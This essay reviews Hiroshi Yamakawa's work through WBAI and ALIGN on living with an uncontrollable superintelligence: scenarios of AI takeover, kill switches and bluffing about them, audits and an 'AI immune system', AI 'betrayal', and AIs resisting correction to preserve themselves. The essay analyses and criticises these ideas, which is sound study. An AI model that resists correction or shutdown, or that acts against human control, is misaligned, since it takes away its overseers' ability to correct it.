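The clearest sign of a turn came in April 2025. *Invitation to Submit* (Yamakawa, 2025) called for papers for a special session, "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI", at ICONIP, an international conference on neural networks to be held in Okinawa that November. Yamakawa signed the call for both the University of Tokyo and WBAI, linked it to WBAI's website, and organised the session with Akira Taniguchi and Takeshi Nakashima of Ritsumeikan University. The session aimed to make AI more interpretable, ethically aligned and safe by using computational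 neuroscience and machine learning.

The list of topics showed less of a change than the title suggested. Contributors could write about alignment or using brain imaging to interpret AI, but also about brain-inspired architectures and biologically plausible learning rules, which researchers had been studying for years without considering safety. The schedule of ICONIP 2025 (2025) also includes WBAI's third international workshop and a tutorial on "A Methodology for Designing Brain-Like AI Software", so the programme covered safety alongside the work of building brain-like AI.

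The WBAI Incentive Award, however, still recognises outstanding contributions to "the development of brain-inspired artificial general intelligence", as Yamakawa (2026) writes in *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*. His 2025 call, *Calling for Applications*, described the award in much the same way, and neither call mentions safety. Anyone may apply for the award, a certificate and 50,000 yen for work from the previous five years. One of the 2025 winners, Meysam Hashemi, helped to build a "virtual brain twin" and worked on models of individual patients' brain connections. The other, Aran Nayebi, used simulated bodies and whole-brain data to reverse-engineer natural intelligence. Earlier prizes went to an algorithm based on a theory of consciousness and to virtual environments for testing animal intelligence.

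The award is weak evidence about WBAI's priorities, since the sum is small and annual calls tend to keep their old wording. Still, Yamakawa was sending the call to neuroscientists in April 2026, well after the safety session, and evidently saw no need to revise it.

### The AI Alignment Network

Much of the alignment work took place in a separate organisation, the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese nonprofit that aims to build a community of researchers and practitioners around AI safety. Takahashi chairs it, and Yamakawa is one of its directors. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai runs Araya, an AI and neuroscience company whose staff had worked with WBAI on the Japanese version of the Asilomar principles.

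ALIGN's founding date is unclear. Takahashi's slides, presented on 30 June 2024, give it as September 2024. He may have meant a planned formal launch, or the date may be a mistake, since he also dates the founding of the Future of Life Institute to 2024, ten years too late. ALIGN was already active in June, with about 100 active members on Slack, webinars, and study groups on topics such as AI governance. It was about to launch what Takahashi called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Its goal for the next year and a half was to make AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan.

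ALIGN's research does not depend on copying the brain. One project was about when transformers, the networks behind language models, learn structure from their training data. In another, Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi studied whether a society of humans, AI and superintelligence could be stable. Takahashi's list of ALIGN projects also includes Yamakawa's proposal for a field called post-singularity symbiosis, the study of how people could live with superintelligence they cannot control.

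The forum where Takahashi spoke shows the same division. Its invited speakers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and OIST's *Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024) names nine organisers, including ALIGN but not WBAI. The two organisations share leaders, but Yamakawa and Takahashi tended to do their general AI safety work through ALIGN, while WBAI kept to safety work that involves the brain.

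### Why Japan says little about existential risk

Takahashi wanted ALIGN to fill a gap in Japan, where discussion had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, copyright and fake news, and few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. Yamakawa offered an explanation in Shoka Kadoi's thread *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

Four of the reasons Yamakawa gives are cultural. Polytheism and friendly robots in anime encourage people to see AI as a partner, so they underestimate the danger. *Sontaku*, the habit of anticipating what superiors want, discourages dissent. People prefer to discuss specific situations, such as drafting a regulation, but existential risk is abstract. "Agile governance", Japan's policy of adapting rules as technology changes, tends to delay action on long-term risks. Two more reasons are psychological.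 People do not realise how feasible AGI is, and they find it hard to take such a large risk seriously. The last two are international. Most of the debate is in English, and other countries expect little of Japan because it has little presence in AI technology or strategy.

Yamakawa presented this as his own reflection on the thread, without a survey, and some of the items are open to dispute. A lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years had already raised the preference for concrete cases and agile governance, but thought Japan's flexible approach was wiser than the European Union's. The lawyer advised presenting the same risks in more concrete terms. Another commenter expected such arguments to do well in a country famous for avoiding risk.

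The practical reasons have more support. According to *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many Japanese decision-makers want to learn more about AI but lack material in their own language. The post describes Japanese culture as optimistic about technology but also valuing caution, and suggests that building support for AI safety there might take less effort than in most Western countries. In *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a teacher of technical AI safety in Tokyo writes that lack of awareness was the biggest hurdle in Asia's middle powers until quite recently. Translation and teaching can fix both problems, and ALIGN was doing some of each.

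Yamakawa's first reason, that the Japanese hope of living alongside AI makes people complacent, also applies to his own work, since mutual alignment is a version of that hope. But he came to it because he fears that control will fail.

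## Yamakawa's proposals for living with superintelligence

If people cannot control superintelligence, their survival depends on how it treats them. From this, Yamakawa and Matsuo concluded in *Life revolution scenario* (2023) that humanity should hand its position as the planet's technological ruler to a society of digital life forms, so that life could last. From 2024, Yamakawa examined what might happen to people in such a world and how they could prepare. Brain-like AI plays only a small part in these papers.

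### Five futures

In January 2024, Yamakawa published *Investigating Alternative Futures*, an English version of a Japanese paper from the previous November. The paper centers on a flowchart. Following the 2023 paper, he assumes that superintelligent machines could maintain their own hardware and live together peacefully without human help.

The chart begins with whether people can build superintelligence, whether they can stop the race to build it, and whether they can control the result. If superintelligence never arrives, or if people keep it under control, humanity still has to survive every other existential risk, such as nuclear war. If control fails, the outcome depends on the machines' ethics.

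| World | How the chart leads there | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Superintelligence never arrives or stays under control, and people manage all other risks | They carry on much as they do now |
| Disaster | People fail to manage another risk, or an uncontrolled superintelligence cares nothing for life on Earth | Catastrophe, possibly extinction |
| Protector god | The superintelligence is benevolent and values the continuation of life | They live under its management |
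| Successor | It is benevolent, but reduces suffering by reducing life, and stays on to finish the task | They die out gently |
| End of life | It reasons in the same way, but ends its own existence too | They die out gently, with everything else |

Three of these worlds have a benevolent superintelligence, and humanity dies out in two of the three. Yamakawa took this possibility from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has described an AI that compassionately phases out life by preventing births. People would therefore need a superintelligence to value their continued existence, in addition to being benevolent.

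Yamakawa expects a superintelligence to override any human-centred ethics that its makers give it. He bases his hope that it might still be benevolent on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. An agent needs certain things, such as freedom and knowledge, to pursue its purposes, so it claims a right to them. It bases this claim only on being an agent with purposes, so to be consistent it must grant the same right to every other agent. Yamakawa summarises the result as treating others as you would like them to treat you.

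The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. A machine can need electricity without believing that anyone has a duty to supply it. If it just takes what it needs, it has claimed no right that it could extend to others. Yamakawa's own comparison is also discouraging. He writes that superintelligence will relate to people roughly as people now relate to animals, and that people can expect decent treatment only if it does not see them as pests. Most people accept that pigs have purposes, but this does not stop many of them from eating pork.

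### Post-singularity symbiosis

That June, in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) proposed a new field called post-singularity symbiosis (PSS). It would study how humanity could adapt and survive, keeping as much as possible of its current values, once a lasting superintelligence dominates the world. He gives three premises: an uncontrollable superintelligence will probably arrive; whichever superintelligence survives will want to preserve its software and the hardware that runs it; and people should accept both conditions and look for ways to keep their values within them.

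The premise about survival comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, as surviving a shutdown was for Omohundro's chess machine. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to protect itself, but a weaker reason to expect, as Yamakawa does, that it will put people second, because a machine that truly wanted human welfare would protect itself to serve that goal. He replied a month later that a sufficiently intelligent AI will increasingly ignore goals that came from outside. But instrumental convergence is a reason to expect the opposite. Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, since an agent that lets its goals drift is less likely to achieve them.

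Yamakawa divides the research into three areas: analysing superintelligence, guiding it and strengthening humanity. Analysts would simulate societies of AI agents to see what values develop, and estimate when superintelligence would stop needing people. Until then, people might be useful to it as workers or as a source of examples, as human games were for the Go program AlphaGo. Work on strengthening humanity includes finding purpose in a world without traditional jobs, building decentralised societies and settling space.

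Some of the proposals for guidance conflict with each other. Researchers would look for ways to encourage "universal altruism" in superintelligence and build a good relationship with it, perhaps with a brain-like AGI as interpreter. They would also consider a global switch for attacking it with electromagnetic pulses, and bluffing that humanity has various kill switches. Yamakawa says these threats are meant to make the superintelligence more robust against attack, but he warns that they could destroy trust. A superintelligence would probably also see through the bluff.

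He presents PSS as a precaution. Nobody would need the results if superintelligence took more than a century to arrive, humanity decided to stop developing it, or somebody found a way to control it. This is a sensible case for studying the subject, since a fallback is worth having even if control might be possible. But Yamakawa's list also includes preparing to raise the intelligence of a new superintelligence as fast as possible, partly in case of threats from extraterrestrials. If people still had some control at that point, raising its intelligence would make them more likely to lose it.

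### Could a society of digital life last?

In July 2024 Yamakawa considered how to keep machines from destroying one another in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, which lists WBAI and ALIGN among his affiliations. If the machines did destroy one another, they could hardly look after people. He used a type of diagram from the study of industrial failures to break the problem into smaller ones and match each with a solution.

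The large problem is that life on Earth reproduces exponentially. Each group makes near-copies of itself, favours its own kind and takes what resources it can, and restrained groups lose to greedy ones. This rivalry was tolerable while living things could do only local damage, but nuclear weapons and engineered viruses make it a threat to all life.

Yamakawa argues that digital beings could escape this pattern. They could design new members for particular tasks instead of producing offspring like themselves. They could share all their designs and communicate reliably with members very different from themselves. A digital being can also stay dormant for years and restart from saved data, so a digital society could keep most of its members switched off and use few resources. Yamakawa concludes that such a society, if properly designed, could be a stable foundation for human society.

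The argument shows that digital beings could live this way, but not that they would. Software is far easier to copy than an animal, so a program that copied itself without restraint could spread faster than any species. Something would have to stop it, and the phrase "properly designed" obscures that problem. The last step is also doubtful, because a society that saves resources by running only the members it needs has an obvious reason to limit the resources it gives to eight billion people.

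A LessWrong reader raised a related worry that harsh economic competition might push digital beings to sacrifice their values for efficiency. The reader also wanted humanity's digital heirs to have fully human minds and emotions, and saw handing the future to unfeeling machines as a kind of surrender.

### The benevolent convergence hypothesis

In February 2025 Yamakawa combined these ideas in a plan, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*. NAIA stands for "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement". He writes that an AI might preserve humanity out of self-interest or ethics. Self-interest will weaken as AI learns to maintain its own hardware and power supply, but he hopes ethics will grow stronger. The most dangerous period is when AI no longer needs people and does not yet care about them.

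Yamakawa's hope about ethics is the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", that some advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions involving its environment, initial design and algorithms. He leaves it to future research to specify these conditions, and says he has not proved the hypothesis.

The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not contradict the claim that *some* AI may become benevolent under *some* conditions. But stated that cautiously, the hypothesis predicts very little. A bolder version would be that minds tend to become kinder as they become more intelligent. The orthogonality thesis doesn't strictly rule this out either, since a tendency can have exceptions, but it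 means that intelligence alone would not be enough to produce kindness.

Yamakawa's papers suggest three reasons a superintelligence might treat people well. The first is Gewirth's moral argument, from which it might learn what it ought to do, but a machine can understand a moral argument without caring about it. The second is its dependence on people, which gives it a motive, but Yamakawa says this dependence will fade. The third is cooperation among many AIs, which might teach them rules against destructive behaviour, but those rules would protect only those strong enough to matter to the AIs, and people might not be. The case for danger is stronger than the case for hope, because self-preservation helps with almost any goal, while kindness to the powerless does not.

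Yamakawa has another reason for adopting the hypothesis. He writes in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), a technical report for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, that human efforts would be futile if benevolent convergence were impossible. This is a reason to act as if the hypothesis were true, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. It also holds only if people have no other way to survive. His 2024 flowchart included two other ways, stopping the race and keeping control, and efforts toward either would become more valuable if convergence were impossible.

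Yamakawa proposes an organisation that AIs would trust more than any other human institution, with selected AIs as special advisers. It would audit AI systems continuously and widen or narrow their permissions according to the results, with kill switches as a possible safeguard. It would also estimate the risk of "betrayal", his word for an AI rationally deciding that cooperation is no longer in its interest. He hopes publicising this risk would discourage wars, because a war might persuade AIs that people are unreliable partners. The work would start with small trials of the auditing tools and later move to treaties. He leaves open how to measure the risk of betrayal. The organisation would also have to win the trust of the same AIs it could shut down.

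Yamakawa returned to that tension in April with his "identity maintenance framework". An AI that runs for a long time will try to remain the same agent, so it may resist people who want to correct it. He argued for a balance between the AI's self-defence and its openness to correction, but did not work out where it should lie.

### The manifesto and emergent machine ethics

Yamakawa then took his ideas to the public with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a single sentence that he launched on 13 June 2025 at Interop Tokyo, a technology trade show. Signatories declare that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is to let humans, AIs and other intelligences "live in symbiosis and flourish together", protecting each other's well-being and averting catastrophe. Signing involves no specific commitments. The announcement suggests follow-up activities, such as encouraging leading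 AI systems to respect the well-being of other intelligences, helping society adapt to changing values, and restraining human conflicts that could harm those systems.

The manifesto is based on research in emergent machine ethics, the study of how AIs might develop ethics through dealing with one another and with people. Yamakawa had included it in the NAIA plan, and he wrote a post on the need for it in August 2025. That December, Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues set out a research programme in *Emergent Machine Ethics* (2025). They argue that control will fail because human supervisors cannot keep up with AI, fixed values go out of date, and nobody can manage the behaviour of groups of AIs one system at a time.

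Their alternative has three parts. Researchers would first use existing methods, such as having AIs imitate people, to give AIs human values as a starting point from which the AIs would develop their own ethics. AIs and people would then use a shared platform to evaluate each other's conduct, and AIs would learn to refuse requests to build weapons or malicious software. Meanwhile, theorists would use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find out under what conditions cooperative ethics lasts.

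The theorists' main tool would be the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that a few individuals with a different one cannot displace. Let E(A, B) be the payoff from playing strategy A against strategy B. Then S is stable if, for every rival T,

E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

A simple example shows why including people is hard. Suppose AIs following S cooperate with each other, which gives each a benefit b, and also protect people, which reduces that benefit by c. AIs following T cooperate just as well but ignore people. If the S-followers treat both types alike, E(S, S) = b − c and E(T, S) = b. The AIs that ignore people do better, so they spread. Protecting people becomes stable only if people give back something worth more than c, or if other AIs impose a penalty of more than c for neglecting them. The evaluation platform could deliver such a penalty,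 but the AIs would need a reason to impose it.

Yamakawa and his co-authors hope, but do not claim, that good ethics will emerge by itself. They acknowledge that AIs might settle on other norms and that real cooperation may be impossible if superintelligence is much more powerful than people. This position is more careful than the NAIA paper's because it turns the missing conditions into something researchers can look for. The work was still theoretical, and simulations with small agents may not carry over to superintelligence.

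### An immune system for AI

The "AI immune system", the most practical of the proposals, would be a decentralised network that detects harmful AI activity and quickly isolates it or shuts it down. Yamakawa presented it at a public event in Tokyo on 22 July 2025, which *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes. He was particularly concerned about an "agent chain reaction", in which AI agents trigger one another faster than people can respond.

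Kazuya Saginawa, the head of the AI company bitgrit, said his company already uses digital credentials to certify who made an AI model and that nobody has tampered with it. Members of its community also audit the models. The speakers also wanted simple automatic responses, such as stopping a system within ten seconds if it uses an abnormal amount of computing power. They had no firm answer for AI from abroad whose workings they could not inspect.

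Saginawa asked how anyone would decide what counts as deviant in a society of AIs with different beliefs. Yamakawa replied that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. He did not say who would write those rules, and the immune system would need them before it could act on anything subtler than a spike in computing power. The immune system would also rely on AIs to police other AIs, so somebody would already have to know how to make those AIs trustworthy.

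Another speaker, the AI safety researcher Yusuke Hayashi, suggested using messages to influence the beliefs of groups of AIs, much as an election campaign influences voters. He called this "cognitive warfare against AI". It might work where nobody can physically shut a system down, but it fits poorly with a manifesto about protecting each other's well-being.

### The reception

Nine people signed the manifesto before its launch, including the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, the mathematical neuroscientist Shunichi Amari and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase, who had joined Yamakawa's online discussion about evolution in 2019. Support then grew slowly. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa wrote that people were hesitating for various reasons, and he started a series of public events to win them over.

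At the first dialogue, on 15 July, speakers discussed why people were not signing the manifesto. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* gives four reasons. People who expect AI to overtake humanity very suddenly find symbiosis unrealistic. Western Christian cultures tend to see humans as the world's rulers. Employees of AI companies cannot easily contradict their employers, who describe AI as a tool. Many people are also instinctively afraid of a more intelligent being. Only the first reason is an argument against the manifesto itself. The panel proposed faster work on defensive technology and a society of many different AIs, but a sudden takeover would leave very little time for either.

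Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who had signed early, answered those who regard AI as only a tool by pointing to shogi, where AI now beats every human player. The champion Sota Fujii trains with AI, and the game has become more popular. He concluded that people can live in symbiosis with a tool. His example may reassure people about today's AI, but a shogi program has no interests that could conflict with Fujii's.

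An audience member asked what humans can offer AIs. Yamakawa answered that biological societies have developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AIs could use them as a reference. This gives AIs a reason to study living things, but a much weaker reason to keep billions of people alive and well, especially once the AIs have learned what they wanted to know.

A LessWrong reader raised a similar objection to the announcement, writing that equal coexistence with superintelligence would first require solving the alignment or control problem. A supporter replied that the manifesto did not require equality and implied more spending on alignment, and that exploring outcomes in which AI is only partly aligned was useful. The defence is reasonable, but the critic had not misread *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which was launched with a call for "equal coexistence with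 AI".

Yamakawa published seven posts on the forum between January 2024 and August 2025, which together drew only five comments. The paper on digital life scored 19 in readers' votes, but no other post scored above 7, and the NAIA plan and the identity maintenance framework had negative scores. With so little discussion, the scores are better evidence of a lack of interest than of any flaw in the arguments.

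Yamakawa helped run two workshops at AAAI, a large AI conference. The first, on post-singularity symbiosis, took place at AAAI-25 in the United States on 3 March 2025. The second, on machine ethics, took place at AAAI-26 in Singapore on 26 January 2026. In its preface, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka (2026) describe it as the first international workshop, to their knowledge, to explicitly connect formal methods with emergent approaches. Because Yamakawa helped run the workshops, they are better evidence that he found collaborators than that the field had accepted his ideas.

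### The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter

Yamakawa brought this work together in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), rather than in WBAI. ALIGN's *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026) gives the chapter's start date as 1 January 2026 and describes it as a continuation of post-singularity symbiosis and the NAIA vision. Yamakawa chairs the chapter, and its thirteen councillors work in fields including robotics, neuroscience, legal philosophy and the sociology of risk. He invited researchers on the AI immune system and emergent machine ethics to join, and asked for volunteers and donations.

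The chapter's founding statement had left its mission to be decided later. By 1 March the chapter had published a logo and relaunched its website. Two weeks later, researchers from ALIGN, Kyoto University and several other institutions released *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), which argues that one-sided control of AI cannot deal with society-wide problems such as polarisation. One of the chapter's councillors proposed collective predictive coding, a theory of how separate minds come to share meanings, but the paper may not have come out of the chapter's own work.
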